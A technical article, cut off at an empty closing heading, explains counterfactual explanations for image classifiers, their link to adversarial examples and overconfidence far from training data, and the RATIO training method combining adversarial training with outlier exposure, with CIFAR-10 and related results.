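# Counterfactual Explanations from Classifiers Trained to Be Uncertain Off-Distribution

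## Counterfactual explanations and the problem of misplaced confidence

A counterfactual explanation explains a single decision by a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as loan applications or photographs into a fixed set of classes. It is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, that the classifier puts into a different class. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year but would have approved it at £45,000. The counterfactual is the same applicant with the higher income, and the explanation is the £15,000 difference.

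The loan example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. The paper was about European data-protection law, and much of the appeal was practical, because an applicant can learn what counted against her and contest it or act on it without looking inside the software. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) traces the underlying idea back to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, for whom "if S were so, Q would be so" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. This is why the explanation should give the smallest change that would get the loan approved. Raising an applicant's income and changing her job and address might also get her the loan, but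 she could not tell which of the three had mattered.

The counterfactual for a photograph is another photograph. If a classifier labels a picture "dog", the nearest picture it labels "cat" should ideally have a shorter muzzle and pointed ears. This doesn't happen with ordinary neural networks. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) searched for counterfactuals using a normally trained network and got the original picture back with fine-grained noise on it, which the network assigned to the new class with very high confidence.

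### The search, and its double

A neural network computes a function $f_w$, where $w$ stands for its numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labelled examples. The counterfactual search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. Wachter and colleagues write it as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the candidate and $y'$ the output that the candidate should produce. In classification, $y'$ stands for the target class, the class that the counterfactual is meant to reach. The squared term pulls $x'$ towards the target and the distance $d$ holds it near the original, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them. In practice Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$ at one value of $\lambda$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the output is close enough.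 They start from several random points, because the search can get stuck in poor local solutions, and keep the best result.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $d$. Their default adds up the absolute change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data, which favours changing only a few features. They also tried plain squared distance, on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from an earlier grade average, an entrance-exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1. The search looked for the change that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. For one student it returned a race of 0.9. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of −1.6. With three features a person can spot such impossible values and adjust the distance, as they did, but nobody can do that by hand for thousands of pixels.

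Four years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had run nearly the same search for a different reason. They wanted the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a network assign it a chosen label $l$, with every pixel staying in its legal range. That constrained problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum. Carlini and Wagner restate it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) as

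$$\min_{x'}\ \ c\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}_l(x')$$

where the loss is small when the network gives label $l$ a high probability. Divide through by $c$, write $\lambda$ for $1/c$, and this is Wachter's objective again, apart from the exact choice of loss and distance.

The results explained nothing that a person could recognise. Szegedy and colleagues made changes that are hard to see to photographs that a well-known image network had classified correctly, and the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. They also compared their changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Heavy noise (standard deviation 1) left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, found by the search, brought its accuracy to zero. Inputs that flip a classifier's decision in this way, although a person sees no change of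 class, are now called adversarial examples.

For simple models one can see exactly why the two searches agree. If the score is linear, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, the shortest step that brings it to a desired value $s$ is

$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

and there is only one such step, whatever the person running the search wants it for. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked through the case of locally linear models and found that Wachter's method and two standard attacks coincide under certain settings.

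Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought such changes fail to explain because attackers use poor distance measures, which spread tiny changes over every pixel, and because the resulting images fall slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a network, so concentrating the change does not turn it into an explanation. Some adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed, so it is odd to say they fall outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift argue that an explanation changes features that mean something to the person receiving it, such as a loan applicant's income, while an adversarial example changes features that don't, such as the brightness of one pixel.

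Freiesleben replies that researchers have built adversarial examples out of perfectly meaningful tabular features, and what look like meaningful counterfactuals out of pixels. His own criterion is whether the classifier is wrong. Imagine one that never errs. It still has counterfactuals, since some picture of a 9 lies closest to any given picture of a 3, but it has no adversarial examples at all. (He adds a lesser difference: a counterfactual has to be as close as possible, while an attack only has to be close enough.)

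This account seems more useful for images because it puts the fault in the classifier, which suggests something to fix. Freiesleben also explains why the search so often ends in error. The training images occupy very little of the enormous space of possible images, so a search for the nearest input with a different label will probably end somewhere the classifier has had no examples to learn from. This doesn't explain why the classifier gives a confident answer there, with no evidence to go on.

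### High confidence without evidence

A classifier with $K$ classes computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The probability $p_k(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $k$. The probabilities add up to one for every input, including inputs that belong to none of the classes, and they depend only on the differences between logits. The formula does not measure whether the input resembles the training data.

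A one-dimensional example shows how misplaced confidence can affect a counterfactual search. The training set has one point of class A at $x=-1$ and one of class B at $x=+1$. A reasonable classifier has logit $-x$ for A and $x$ for B. Its confidence in B is then $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, which is 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.88 at the training point $x=1$. At $x=5$, four units beyond the only training example of B, the confidence is 0.99995. A search for a counterfactual to the point at $x=-1$ stops at $x=1$, on a real member of B, if it requires a confidence of 0.88. If it requires 0.99, it stops at about $x=2.3$, and if it maximises confidence, it never stops.

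Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of real networks behaves in the same way. A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function $\max(0,t)$, and the usual convolutional and residual image classifiers belong to the family. Such a network cuts the input space into finitely many regions $Q_1,\dots,Q_R$ with flat sides, and on each region its logits are linear up to a constant: $f(x)=V^l x+a^l$ on $Q_l$. Suppose that no matrix $V^l$ has two identical rows, a condition that practically any trained network should meet. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon>0$ there is a scaling factor $\alpha>0$ and a class $k$ with

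$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r(\alpha x)}}\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon$$

and the confidence tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. In words: pick almost any direction, walk far enough, and the network becomes as confident as you like.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the toy example. The regions are convex and there are finitely many, so a ray from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate along the ray, and since the rows of $V^l$ differ, one logit almost always grows faster than the others. The gap between it and the others grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only moves the problem further from the origin. In the toy example, halving the logits means the classifier reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at $x=10$ instead of $x=5$.

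The theorem assumes an unbounded space, so strictly speaking it does not apply to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues nevertheless measured high confidence on images unlike the training data. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded its confidence in its top class. This averaged 95% on test photographs, 80% on pictures of house numbers, which fit none of the ten classes, and 82% on smoothed random noise. When they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point where the network was most confident, the average rounded to 100%, and the images they found still looked like noise. They also scaled up noise images as in the theorem and then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. The network gave 99.9% of these images a confidence above 95%.

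Inputs like the house numbers and the noise are off-distribution, meaning that they are unlike anything the classifier learned to label. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. It often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence.

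### Two reasons to be unsure

A classifier's low confidence can be justified by either of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. A digit classifier shown a shirt is uncertain in this way because it was not trained on shirts, and a few thousand labelled shirts would fix the problem. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real overlap between the classes. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key et al., 2021) illustrates it with a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. More training digits would not resolve the ambiguity, since people who write like that sometimes mean a 4 and sometimes a 9.

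Delaney and colleagues give the standard way to split the total. Write $\Theta$ for the network's weights, treated as unknown because many settings fit the training data about equally well. Then

$$\mathbb{V}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{V}\bigl(\mathbb{E}(y\mid x,\Theta)\bigr)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl(\mathbb{V}(y\mid x,\Theta)\bigr)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic term measures how much the predictions differ between plausible settings of the weights, and the aleatoric term measures how much doubt remains within each setting. Suppose there are two equally plausible settings and two classes, coded 0 and 1. If both settings give class 1 a probability of one half, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one setting gives class 1 a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the total is again 0.25, but all of it is epistemic. The averaged confidence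 is one half in both cases. A single confidence value therefore cannot show which kind of doubt is present, and for the shirt it shows no doubt.

### What a good counterfactual has to satisfy

Three standards recur in the literature on counterfactuals, and the point at $x=5$ in the toy example does well on two of them. It has validity because the classifier assigns it to the target class, B. It lacks plausibility, which is how closely a counterfactual resembles real members of the target class (Schut and colleagues call this being realistic), because the only real member of B is at $x=1$. It does well on faithfulness, the match between a counterfactual and what the classifier has learned about the target class, because this classifier has learned that points further to the right are better examples of B.

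A method can just as easily fail in the opposite way, by producing realistic counterfactuals that reveal very little about the classifier. For example, a method that always returns the nearest training example of the target class gives plausible counterfactuals, because they are real data, and they are valid whenever the classifier labels them correctly. But two classifiers that had learned quite different rules would get the same counterfactual as long as both labelled it correctly. To be informative about the classifier, a counterfactual has to be realistic because of something in the classifier.

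### Making confidence track the data

Schut and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what is missing from an ordinary classifier. A realistic counterfactual $x'$ for the target class $y'$ should be probable among members of that class, and

$$p(x'\mid y')\ \propto\ p(y'\mid x')\;p(x')$$

Softmax confidence estimates $p(y'\mid x')$, the probability of class $y'$ given the input $x'$. It leaves out $p(x')$, how likely such an input is to occur. A separate generative model could estimate $p(x')$, but the counterfactual's realism might then come from that model, which would make the explanation less faithful to the classifier. The alternative is to train the classifier itself to become less confident as inputs move away from the data.

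Such classifiers exist, at least in simple form. Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence of a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points, approaches $1/K$ for every class far from all of those points. In the toy example, replace the logit for A with $2e^{-(x+1)^2}$ and the logit for B with $2e^{-(x-1)^2}$. Confidence in B is then:

| Input $x$ | Linear logits | Bump-shaped logits |
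|---|---|---|
| −1 (training point, A) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (training point, B) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.50 |

The classifiers agree to two decimals at both training points, so test data from the same places would hardly show a difference between them. The difference appears in the counterfactual search. Maximising confidence in B sends the input towards infinity with linear logits, whereas with bumps, confidence peaks at about $x=1.03$, almost exactly on the real member of B.

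If a classifier's confidence falls away from the data, then raising its confidence in a target class should move an input towards real members of that class. This is the central idea behind counterfactuals from uncertainty-aware classifiers. With two points on a line, it works almost by construction. Images are harder because adversarial examples lie very close to real photographs. A classifier can have suitably low confidence on distant noise and still misclassify a photo of a dog when a faint pattern is added. Its confidence in "cat" must also stay low near the dog photo until something catlike appears in the image. Augustin and colleagues designed their training method, RATIO, to meet both requirements.

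## Training a classifier to be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs

RATIO combines two older training methods. One lowers a network's confidence around unfamiliar images, and the other stops small changes from flipping its decisions on familiar ones. Both modify ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy

$$L(t,q)=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}t_j\log q_j$$

where $q$ lists the $K$ confidences that the network outputs for an input and $t$ lists the probabilities it should have output. For a labelled photograph, $t$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. It comes to 0.01 when that confidence is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. (Augustin and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign. Minimising that version would train the network to give the correct class as little probability as possible.)

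### From outlier exposure to RATIO

Ordinary training never shows the network an input that belongs to none of its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed adding such inputs, and tested the idea on both images and text. The added inputs are the training outliers. They carry no labels, and the network learns to give every class the same probability on them. Write $u$ for the uniform list $(1/K,\dots,1/K)$ and $e_y$ for the list with a 1 at class $y$. Outlier exposure then minimises

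$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\bigl[L(e_y,q(x))\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\bigl[L(u,q(x))\bigr]$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of the labelled data, $p_{\text{out}}$ that of the outliers, and $\lambda$ the weight on the outliers. With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is 2.3 when the output is uniform, which is its minimum. It rises to about 6.1 if the network puts 99% on one class and spreads the rest evenly.

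This lowers the confidence on the outliers themselves but not necessarily right beside them. Hein and colleagues had the same idea at about the same time, with noise images as outliers, and found that the network was still highly confident on slightly altered noise. They therefore proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET, which lowers the confidence throughout a ball around each outlier. In the version that Augustin and colleagues use, the second term becomes

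$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_o}L(u,q(z))\Bigr]$$

The maximum is the loss at the point $z$ in the ball where the loss is highest, so if it is low, the loss is low throughout the ball. The original ACET instead penalised the network's highest log-confidence, which Augustin and colleagues found harder to optimise.

Adversarial training does the same for labelled data. It minimises

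$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_i}L(e_y,q(z))\Bigr]$$

so a photograph of a dog should stay a "dog" under every change of length up to $\epsilon_i$. A network that manages this is a robust classifier. The objective contains no outliers, though, so it puts no direct limit on the network's confidence in a picture of a house number.

RATIO is the sum of the two:

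$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_i}L(e_y,q(z))\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_o}L(u,q(z))\Bigr]$$

On CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues set $\epsilon_o$ to 1 and trained two networks, RATIO-0.25 with $\epsilon_i=0.25$ and RATIO-0.5 with $\epsilon_i=0.5$. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of length 1 spread evenly over them moves each by less than 0.02. For ImageNet photographs, which are seven times as wide and as high, they multiplied every radius by seven, which keeps the average change per number the same.

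The radii can't be arbitrarily large. If the ball around an outlier contained a real photograph of a cat, training would push the network towards a uniform output on it. Hein and colleagues argue that this practically never happens when the outliers are noise. It is harder to rule out when the outliers are photographs. Even if the ball contains no real cat photograph, it overlaps the ball around any labelled photograph less than $\epsilon_i+\epsilon_o$ away, and no output can satisfy both terms in the overlap.

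### Finding the worst point

No formula gives the maximum inside each ball, so the training procedure has to search for it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (the name stuck, although here the search climbs). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, takes a step of fixed length $\alpha$ in the steepest direction, and returns to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it:

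$$z_{n+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(z_n+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_z L(t,q(z_n))}{\lVert\nabla_z L(t,q(z_n))\rVert_2}\right)$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the return to the ball and to legal pixel values. Augustin and colleagues take steps of length 0.1, carry over some of the previous step's direction as momentum, and keep the point with the highest loss along the way. Only then do they adjust the weights, to reduce the loss at that point.

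Seven steps are enough to search the small balls around labelled photographs. At 0.1 per step, reaching the edge of an outlier's ball takes ten steps, so the search there starts with 20 steps and increases to 40 during training. On labelled photographs, the search maximizes the highest wrong logit minus the correct one instead of the cross-entropy, because in so few steps this led to points with a higher cross-entropy than maximizing the cross-entropy directly.

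### What confidence measures after this training

Without the maxima, it is possible to work out exactly which output minimises the objective. Suppose the network is flexible enough to produce any output at any input. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each $x$. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of the labelled data and of the outliers at $x$, and $p(y\mid x)$ the probability that a labelled example at $x$ belongs to class $y$. The input $x$ contributes

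$$-\sum_{y=1}^{K}\Bigl[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)+\frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Bigr]\log q(y\mid x)$$

to the loss. Call the square bracket $a_y$. It doesn't depend on the network. The outputs have to add up to 1, so we add a multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to $q(y\mid x)$ to zero, which gives $-a_y/q(y\mid x)+\mu=0$, or $q(y\mid x)=a_y/\mu$. Since the outputs add up to 1, $\mu$ is the sum of all the $a_y$, which is $p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The ideal output is therefore

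$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove an equivalent result and interpret it as a mixture. With some probability the input comes from the labelled data, and the ordinary class probabilities apply. Otherwise it is an outlier, and every class gets probability $1/K$.

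Take ten classes, $\lambda=1$ and an input whose class is not in doubt, so that $p(y\mid x)=1$ for one class. Only the ratio of the two densities then matters:

| $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$ | Ideal confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.991 |

With $\lambda=0$ (ordinary training), the ideal confidence is 1 in every row. Training on outliers thus makes confidence depend on how likely an input is to occur, but only relative to the outliers. A confidence of 91% means that the input is nine times as likely to occur among the labelled data as among whatever images the researchers collected as outliers. Doubling $\lambda$ has the same effect on confidence as halving this ratio.

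The formula also distinguishes the two kinds of doubt, but only in the full set of class probabilities. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, but otherwise typical of the data, gets about 0.5 for each of those classes and almost zero for the other eight. An unmistakable 4 with a density ratio of 0.8 also gets 0.5 for class 4, but the other nine classes get about 0.06 each.

If an input occurs in neither the labelled data nor the outliers, both densities are zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The objective then doesn't constrain the network's output, which depends on how the network generalises. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend choosing outliers whose distribution covers every possible input, which solves the problem in theory. In practice, training uses a finite sample of outliers, and most possible images are far from all of them. The balls in ACET and RATIO extend the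 covered region by only $\epsilon_o$ around each outlier.

These confidences are harder to interpret after calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Half the images in each of RATIO's training batches were outliers, so the trained networks were badly underconfident on real photographs. For RATIO-0.25 on CIFAR-10, confidence and accuracy differed by 26 percentage points on average. Augustin and colleagues corrected this by dividing the logits by 0.43, which reduced the gap to 4.6 points on the same validation images. The division raises the confidences without changing any decision. It would turn the ideal outputs of 0.18 and 0.55 in the table into 0.36 and 0.97. A real network only approximates the ideal, but after this correction it could still give 97% confidence to an input that is no more typical of the data than of the outliers.

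Whether the original confidences were wrong depends on the inputs the classifier is expected to receive. Before the correction, RATIO-0.25 had a calibration gap of 20 points on the test set of photographs, but only 6.6 points on an equal mixture of photographs and randomly labeled outliers. For a network with only adversarial training, the gap rose from 1.1 points on photographs to 24.2 on the mixture.

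### Results on CIFAR-10

In 2020, Augustin and colleagues compared RATIO with the methods it combines. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that the classifier still gets right when an attacker can change each one by up to 0.5. They used Auto-Attack, a set of four attacks considerably stronger than the seven-step search used in training.

They also measured how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 photographs from off-distribution images, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Let $c(x)$ be the classifier's highest confidence on $x$. Then

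$$\text{AUC}=\Pr\bigl[c(x)>c(z)\bigr]+\tfrac12\Pr\bigl[c(x)=c(z)\bigr]$$

where $x$ is a random test photograph and $z$ a random off-distribution image. As a percentage, 100 is perfect separation and 50 is guessing. For the worst-case AUC, an attacker first changes each off-distribution image by up to 1.0 to make the classifier as confident as possible, while the test photographs stay as they are. Both columns average over six sets that the networks had not seen in training: house numbers, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 other classes), pictures of classrooms, ImageNet photographs without the CIFAR-10 classes, and two kinds of noise.

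| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average AUC | Worst-case AUC | Mean confidence off-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 | 31.9 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 | 39.1 |
| Adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| JEM-0 | 92.8 | 40.5 | 75.0 | 14.6 | 69.7 |
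| RATIO-0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 | 33.9 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 | 31.9 |

RATIO and ordinary training have nearly the same average AUC. On unaltered images, outlier exposure scores slightly higher than RATIO and has the same mean confidence as RATIO-0.5. The difference becomes clear when an attack searches near each image for points of high confidence. A classifier trained with outlier exposure gives almost every attacked image more confidence than almost every real photograph. The worst-case column matters for counterfactuals because a counterfactual search also looks for nearby points of high confidence.

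More surprisingly, the outliers also made the network more robust on labelled photographs. Adding them to adversarial training with radius 0.25 raised robust accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5% against attacks of length 0.5, and from 21% to 34% against attacks of length 1.0. ACET reached 52% robust accuracy without any adversarial training on labelled photographs. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the outlier term trains the network to ignore spurious features wherever they occur, and that the extra images reduce overfitting. The second explanation fits their observation that RATIO's robustness was highest at the end of training, whereas adversarial training alone tends to lose robustness in the last epochs.

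JEM-0 is a joint energy model, a network trained to model its inputs as well as classify them. Its developers had written that such a model does not confidently classify nonsensical images. Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this: on uniform noise JEM-0's AUC was 11.8 even without an attack, which means that it was usually more confident about noise than about photographs. Joint energy models have become more robust since then, though not by as much as adversarial training. In tests by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, the original kind got 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs right and an improved one 44%, against 55% for standard adversarial training. Their own method, which combines the two approaches, reached 66%. (Their attack differs from the one in the table, so only the comparisons within their paper count.)

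There are reasons to be cautious about RATIO's worst-case AUC of 84.3. The attacker could change the images by at most 1.0, the same distance covered in training. The attacker's search may also have missed the most confident point, so the true worst-case AUC could be lower than 84.3 but not higher, apart from sampling error. The figure is also an average over test sets with very different results. For RATIO-0.25, the worst-case AUC was 99.8 on uniform noise but 73.0 on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data. The reported robust accuracies may also be slightly too high, because robust accuracy on the test set was used to decide when to stop training.

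### Where the training breaks down

ACET on its own was hard to train. On CIFAR-10, the large network that Augustin and colleagues used for the other methods repeatedly ended with an average confidence near 0.1 on test photographs, meaning it gave all ten classes about equal probability. They also noticed that a 20-step search was often too weak to find the confident points around an outlier, so training did not correct the network at those points and it gradually became less robust. A smaller network solved the problem on CIFAR-10, and the ACET row in the table shows its results. On CIFAR-100 neither size worked, so they left ACET out.

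RATIO contains the same outlier term and trained without trouble. The authors think adversarial training on the labelled photographs stabilises it, but they don't explain how.

RATIO is weakest on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many examples per class. Accuracy fell from 81.5% with ordinary training to 74.4% for RATIO-0.25 and 69.2% for RATIO-0.5. Adversarial training at the same radii did slightly better, with 75.8% and 70.6%, so the outliers reduced accuracy somewhat here. But RATIO was more robust, at 42.4% against 37.3% for the smaller radius. Its worst-case AUC was only about 55, little better than guessing. When the off-distribution images came from CIFAR-10, it fell to 29 for RATIO-0.25, so the classifier was usually more confident on an attacked CIFAR-10 image than on a CIFAR-100 image.

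The number of classes and the similarity between them may matter more here than image size. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "fish", RATIO with the smaller radius lowered accuracy by about one point (95.5% against 96.6%) and had a worst-case AUC of 90.6, compared with 1.8 for outlier exposure. Accuracy dropped unexpectedly at first, and the authors had to mix unaltered photographs back into the training batches to get these results.

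### The choice of outliers

The ideal confidence depends on $p_{\text{out}}$, so training with different outliers gives a different classifier. If the outliers are uniform noise, which has the same density everywhere, the ideal confidence rises and falls with the density of the data. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking images by that density is equivalent to distinguishing the data from uniform noise, and they doubt that training on this task helps much with photographs of unfamiliar objects. Hendrycks and colleagues also found direct evidence against relying on density: generative models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images.

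For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers, Augustin and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as a stand-in for all natural images. House numbers differ so much from ordinary photographs that a network can separate them easily, and training with the outliers raised robust accuracy only from 68.1% to 68.4% at radius 0.5. For CIFAR-100, some outliers were too similar to the task's own images. They included many pictures of people, and CIFAR-100 has the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man". Most of the failed counterfactuals on CIFAR-100 involved these four classes, and Augustin and colleagues suspect that the outliers are the cause. The density ratio supports this explanation, because pictures of people are common in both sets and so the ideal confidence in them is low.

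The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu pointed out that it contained offensive images, as Bitterwolf and colleagues report. Anyone repeating the CIFAR experiments today needs a replacement. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a subset of 300,000 of the images in their code repository, *outlier exposure* (2019). They removed pictures with divisive metadata and pictures of the CIFAR classes. Removing the CIFAR classes should also help a classifier, since every cat among the outliers lowers the ideal confidence in cats.

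Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated outlier exposure training with OpenImages, a public collection of photographs. They set the confidence threshold so that 95% of in-distribution test images pass, then measured what share of off-distribution images also pass. On CIFAR-10, this share fell from 53% with ordinary training to 15% with outlier exposure, averaged over seven test sets, so the basic method doesn't depend on the withdrawn collection. But nearly all of the gain came from images that look very different from CIFAR-10. With outlier exposure, no noise or classroom pictures passed and hardly any celebrity portraits did, while 54% of CIFAR-100 photographs still passed, down from 60%. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, outlier exposure slightly raised the share that passed, from 81% to 85%.

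Other ways of using the same outliers made little difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried adding a "background" class for the outliers, and adding a separate output to distinguish them from data. Across five combinations of datasets, the better variants of each method, including outlier exposure, mistook an average of 18% to 20% of unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. None of these experiments involved an attacker, so they don't show how well RATIO would work with the new outliers.

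### Cheaper detectors and provable guarantees

RATIO takes a lot of computation because each weight update follows dozens of search steps, and it requires training from scratch. Much recent work instead tries to detect unfamiliar inputs with a pretrained network. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to an input 25 times, take the median score, and raise that median if the input looks familiar and its scores vary little. On CIFAR-10, with an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, plain softmax confidence had an AUC of 3.8. Their method raised the AUC to 52.7, or to 58.8 with a better underlying score.

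That is a large improvement, but the detector still does only slightly better than guessing. The attacker in these tests also followed the gradient of the original score, ignoring the smoothing. The figures aren't comparable with RATIO's, because a change of 8/255 in every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 1.7, well beyond the 1.0 in the 2020 tests. Stoica and colleagues concede that networks with adversarial training may still do better against stronger attacks.

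An attacker who knows about the detector can fool the classifier undetected much more often. *TriScore* (2026) tests a detector that combines an energy score with two further checks on four networks, using a threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of ordinary inputs. When the attacker targeted only the classifier, between 16% and 77% of inputs fooled it without setting off the detector, depending on the network. When the attacker targeted both, this rose to between 86% and 99%. The same altered images also got past several standard detectors at least 99% of the time. These results concern detection, not explanation, but a counterfactual search has the same access to the network's gradients as this attacker, so a score added after training would probably do little to stop it.

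Adversarial training may not require a large collection of outliers. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method that defends against attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs without one, and reports improvements over ATD, which it describes as the best earlier defence. If the approach also works for counterfactuals, what a classifier's confidence means would depend less on the choice of outlier images.

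All of these figures come from attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A proof would avoid this problem by bounding the confidence at every point of the ball, including points that no search finds. Augustin and colleagues cite two methods that give such bounds for off-distribution detection, one by Meinke and Hein and the other by Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein. For labelled photographs in datasets like CIFAR-10, they judged in 2020 that provable defences were less accurate than adversarial training and could not match its measured robustness. They left open the problem of proving accuracy, robustness and reliable confidence for a single classifier.

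## Searching for a counterfactual in pixel space

To get a counterfactual from a trained RATIO classifier, the user picks an image $x$, a target class $t$ and a budget $\epsilon$, the largest distance from $x$ that the search may cover. Augustin and colleagues then look for

$$x^{(t)}=\underset{z\in[0,1]^d,\ \lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\ q_t(z)$$

where $q_t(z)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $t$ and $[0,1]^d$ contains every image whose $d$ colour values are legal. The search returns the image $x^{(t)}$ together with its confidence. One of their examples starts from a photograph of a dog that every network they tested got wrong. They set $t$ to "dog" and raised the budget from 0.5 to 3, which gives a row of pictures that become steadily more doglike.

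Wachter and colleagues instead traded distance against the target score with a weight $\lambda$. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, prefer a budget because $\lambda$ has no direct interpretation. With a budget, however, $x^{(t)}$ is no longer the smallest change that flips the decision, because the search uses any budget left after the flip to raise the confidence further. Finding the smallest sufficient change requires running the search at several budgets to see where the decision flips.

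### What a budget buys

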